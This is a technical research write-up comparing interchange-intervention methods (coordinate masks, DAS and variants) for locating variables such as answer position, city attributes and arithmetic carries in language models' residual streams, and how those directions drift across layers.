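A swap that does nothing can score well on some of these variables. In a third of the multiple-choice pairs, the base and source differ only in their letters, so swapping the answer position should have no effect. Half of the city prompts ask about an attribute other than the swapped one. For the carry, half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the base and source have the same carry. These proportions give the approximate baselines in the table. The other columns show the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over layers, in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

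| Variable | Model | Swap with no effect | Whole vector | Coordinate mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0 | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 88 (99) |
| Answer token, color questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0 | 35 (99) | 46 (94) | 86 (95) |
| Answer position, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Answer position, color questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
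| Continent | Gemma-2 2B | 50 | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) |
| Country | Gemma-2 2B | 50 | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 25 | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 25 | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

The benchmark covers 18 combinations of variable, task and model in the residual stream. Averaged across layers, DAS scored higher than the coordinate mask in 17 of them, with a median gap of 7.5 points over all 18. The gap was smaller at the best layer, where the mask matched or beat DAS in five cases.

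Mueller and colleagues conclude that coordinates can be useful units of analysis but that other directions are generally better. However, masks over coordinates had higher average scores than masks over principal components in 16 of 18 cases, and higher than masks over sparse-autoencoder features in all 16 cases with both scores.

This doesn't establish that the native axes are special. The color questions had only about 100 training examples, which Mueller and colleagues suspect was too few to find good principal components. The benchmark also has no masks in randomly rotated copies of the stream, so we can't tell from it whether native coordinates do better than arbitrary axes. The small preference for native coordinates found by de Varda and colleagues would suggest that they do.

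### How much of the stream the swaps replaced

A high mask score doesn't mean that a few coordinates hold the variable. For the answer token in Llama on ARC-Easy, swapping the whole vector also reached 100% at the best layer. This swap has to work at the last token after the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. A mask that selected all 4,096 coordinates would do equally well there. Mueller and colleagues did not penalize large masks or report how many coordinates the masks selected.

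The DAS subspaces had fixed sizes: 16 dimensions each for the answer position and the carry, an eighth of the stream for a city attribute (512 dimensions in Llama), and half the stream for the answer token (2,048 in Llama). The answer-token scores are therefore weak evidence of dedication for either method, since DAS replaced half the stream and the mask may have replaced more.

The answer position is a better test. On the color questions in Llama, DAS reached 91% at its best layer using only 0.4% of the stream's dimensions, while a mask of unlimited size reached 73%. If the answer position had its own coordinates, a mask selecting them should have worked too. The gap suggests that the variable occupies a small subspace that is not aligned with the coordinate axes.

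However, the search may have missed better masks. It did for the answer token in Qwen, where the best mask it found scored 94%, although swapping every coordinate scored 99%. The training set may have been too small. On ARC-Easy, which provided about 9,000 training examples, the best mask for the answer position came within 2 points of DAS in Llama and 8 points in Gemma.

Even so, the ARC-Easy masks don't show that the answer position has its own coordinates. As calculated earlier, a mask over an eighth of the stream can control a binary variable that lies along a single oblique direction.

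### Separating one attribute from another

Huang and colleagues measured whether a swap isolates an attribute. Their score averages how often the swap changes the target attribute as intended and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. They tested Llama2-7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each kind of swap, the table shows the best result across layers.

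| Swap | Score on new names or words | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Coordinate mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Coordinate mask trained to isolate the attribute | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS trained to isolate the attribute | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50, because it would leave both the target and everything else unchanged. The coordinate masks barely exceed that. Training for isolation widened DAS's lead from 4.3 to 6.4 points on new names or words, and from 7.5 to 11.7 on new prompts. We would expect this if the attributes occupy partly separate subspaces that aren't aligned with the coordinate axes.

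As Huang and colleagues increased the swapped part from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions, the swaps generally changed the target attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more. The version of DAS trained for isolation scored high with 4% of the dimensions, or about 160.

None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The directions for country and language might overlap, or later layers might compute the language from the country. In the second case, changing the country would change the language even if the residual stream stored the two in orthogonal directions.

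All five methods swap orthogonal subspaces, which can't cleanly separate overlapping directions. An invertible linear map, like the one that recovered the count in one of Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks, could separate them, but it couldn't prevent later layers from deriving the language from a changed country. Using such a map could therefore help distinguish overlapping directions from this later computation.

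### Adding non-linear functions to DAS

The benchmark also accepts methods from other researchers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on it. One team entered the track on variables with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small MLP. The table shows layer averages, and a dash means the team did not submit a result.

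| Variable | Model | DAS | With tanh | With an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Llama-3.1 8B | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 8B | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer token, color questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Answer position, color questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Answer position, color questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 | – | 81 |
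| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 53 | – |

The large gains for city attributes don't show that Llama stores those attributes non-linearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the MLP operates only during training. The improvement could therefore come from finding a better linear subspace rather than decoding a non-linear one. The MLP version also did no better than the tanh version on cities, although it can represent many more functions.

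Sutter and colleagues pointed out that flexible maps can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't represent. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to rule this out. An obvious one would be to train the same kind of map on a model with random weights.

### The missing carry

The carry, the benchmark variable most like those in a compiled program, had the weakest results. Gemma's scores were at chance, and Llama's were higher, but probably not because the carry had been located.

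Half of the test pairs differ in the carry but are otherwise similar. In one pair, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. If the base takes the source's carry, the program outputs 82, which is also the source's answer. A swap that moved the tens digit of the answer would therefore pass this test without moving the carry. Mueller and colleagues think this explains the apparent success in Llama's middle layers, because DAS failed completely on random pairs.

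In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched for carries in Olmo-3-7B as it wrote out longer additions step by step. Dalton compared the model after supervised fine-tuning with the final version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with average accuracies of 71% and 74% in the two versions, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written solution, accuracy was only 57% and 61%. Even the higher accuracies may not reflect a stored carry, because a probe can compute the carry from the digits if the residual stream encodes them. Moving the stream along the probe's direction changed the model's preference for the predicted answer no more than moving it along random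 directions.

Dalton then used Boundless DAS, the variant that learns the size of the subspace. The test pairs were stricter than the benchmark's because swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, adding a carry into the tens column of 1232 + 1321 should change the answer from 2553 to 2563. The table shows the results on 64 held-out pairs.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
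|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Model gave the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits stayed the same | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The swap produced the predicted answer for one pair in one version and eight in the other, despite replacing about half the stream.

Swapping whole vectors didn't work either. After screening all the layers on a small set of problems, Dalton replaced the vectors at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. On 64 new pairs, the swap never produced the predicted answer, and in 92% of cases it left all the other digits unchanged. Similar swaps had a small effect in 15 pairs of solutions that the models had written naturally, multiplying the odds of the predicted digit by about 1.2 to 1.5. Dalton treats this result as exploratory.

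### Three explanations

The models may not compute a separate carry. To add 17 and 25 without one, a model could combine a rough estimate, from 38 to 46, with an exact last digit of 2, since only 42 fits both. DAS did find carries in the small recurrent network studied by Chang and colleagues, but they trained that network only to add, whereas a language model may have learned several ways to reach the same sum.

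Another possibility, which Mueller and colleagues raise for Llama, is a non-linear code. The tanh version of DAS did no better than the ordinary one there, but this rules out only one kind of non-linear method. In Olmo, the whole-vector swaps count against this explanation, because replacing an entire vector transfers everything in it, however it is encoded. If the swapped tokens held the carry in a form that later layers used, the target digit should usually have changed. A non-linear code could explain the failure only if it were spread over other tokens.

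The researchers may also have looked in the wrong place. Mueller and colleagues searched two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt. Dalton fitted DAS at two positions in four of Olmo's 32 layers.

Olmo's written solution is a plausible location for the carry. The model often writes a carry down and could use attention to retrieve it at the next column. To test how much the final model relies on this text, Dalton blocked its attention to individual steps of the solution. Blocking the step that used a carry disrupted the corresponding digit about as often as blocking a random step. Also blocking the previous step, where the model usually worked out the carry, was more disruptive than blocking a random pair. However, blocking both steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage wasn't specific to the carry. Still, the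 model may have little need to keep a carry in the residual stream between columns if it can read the value from its own text.

That can't explain the results for Llama, because the benchmark requires an immediate answer. The failure on random pairs and the confusion with the tens digit make it more likely that Llama has no separate carry, though a search of two positions can't establish this.

### Whether variables keep their directions across layers

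A compiled Tracr model keeps each variable in the same coordinates from the layer that writes it to the last layer. The MIB scores don't measure whether a pretrained model does the same, because Mueller and colleagues fit a new mask or subspace at every layer. Variables can also move between tokens. In Gemma, DAS isolated the answer-position variable at the correct option's letter in earlier layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers.

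Later components of a model can erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. In the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied, for example, later attention heads erased most of one earlier head's output, which seemed to be information about token position.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that persist across layers. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual-stream vectors from every layer of a language model, so each feature has the same direction at every layer. If a model wrote a value along a reserved direction and left it there, the matching feature should become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

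Most features were active at only a single layer for any one token, but at several layers across ten million tokens. For example, a feature might be active at layer 3 for one word and at layer 5 for another, without staying active between those layers for either word. In the Pythia models, a feature's variance over layers for a single token was typically only 1% to 10% of its total variance over layers.

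Lawson and colleagues then used existing linear maps to translate each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Features stayed active for a given token over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The researchers describe this drift as a significant obstacle to finding computational variables with sparse autoencoders.

However, a feature that switches off may still be present in the stream. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features of each vector. The stream's vectors also grow in norm from layer to layer, and the method rescales them all to the same variance. A value that stayed unchanged in the stream would therefore look weaker at later layers and could drop out of the top 32.

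*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured more directly how directions drift in 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 Small. From one layer to the next, the directions for a set of concepts turned by about 29 degrees, mostly as a rigid group. Oskin estimated each rotation from the stream vectors, without fitting it to the concepts. These rotations accounted for the concepts' new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that the directions hadn't changed.

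A layer can turn directions in this way even though it only adds to the stream. If the stream holds (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 0.55), the result is (1, 0.55), which points 29 degrees away from the original. Adding (−0.55, 0) to (0, 1) turns that vector by the same angle in the same direction, so the two vectors remain orthogonal.

A variable could therefore have its own subspace at every layer without occupying the same dimensions throughout. Rigid rotation preserves the angles between variables, so variables that were orthogonal at one layer would stay orthogonal at the next. But a mask or subspace fitted at one layer would gradually become misaligned with them at later layers. After three turns of 29 degrees in the same plane, a direction would be almost perpendicular to its original orientation. If the turns were in unrelated planes, it would drift more slowly.

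Oskin's concepts aren't program variables. Over the layers in which the model forms its prediction, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change in the residual-stream vectors, and most of the rest was new content. The results come from the five of nine training runs that produced usable models.

Two of the models, trained from different random starts, stored their concepts in almost unrelated directions. This alone doesn't rule out a dedicated coordinate for each concept, because the coordinates could differ between models. Oskin also trained models to keep the residual stream's entries uncorrelated in a randomly chosen basis through the earlier layers. These models adopted the basis and performed no worse on downstream tests, so good performance doesn't seem to depend on the axes that ordinary training produces.
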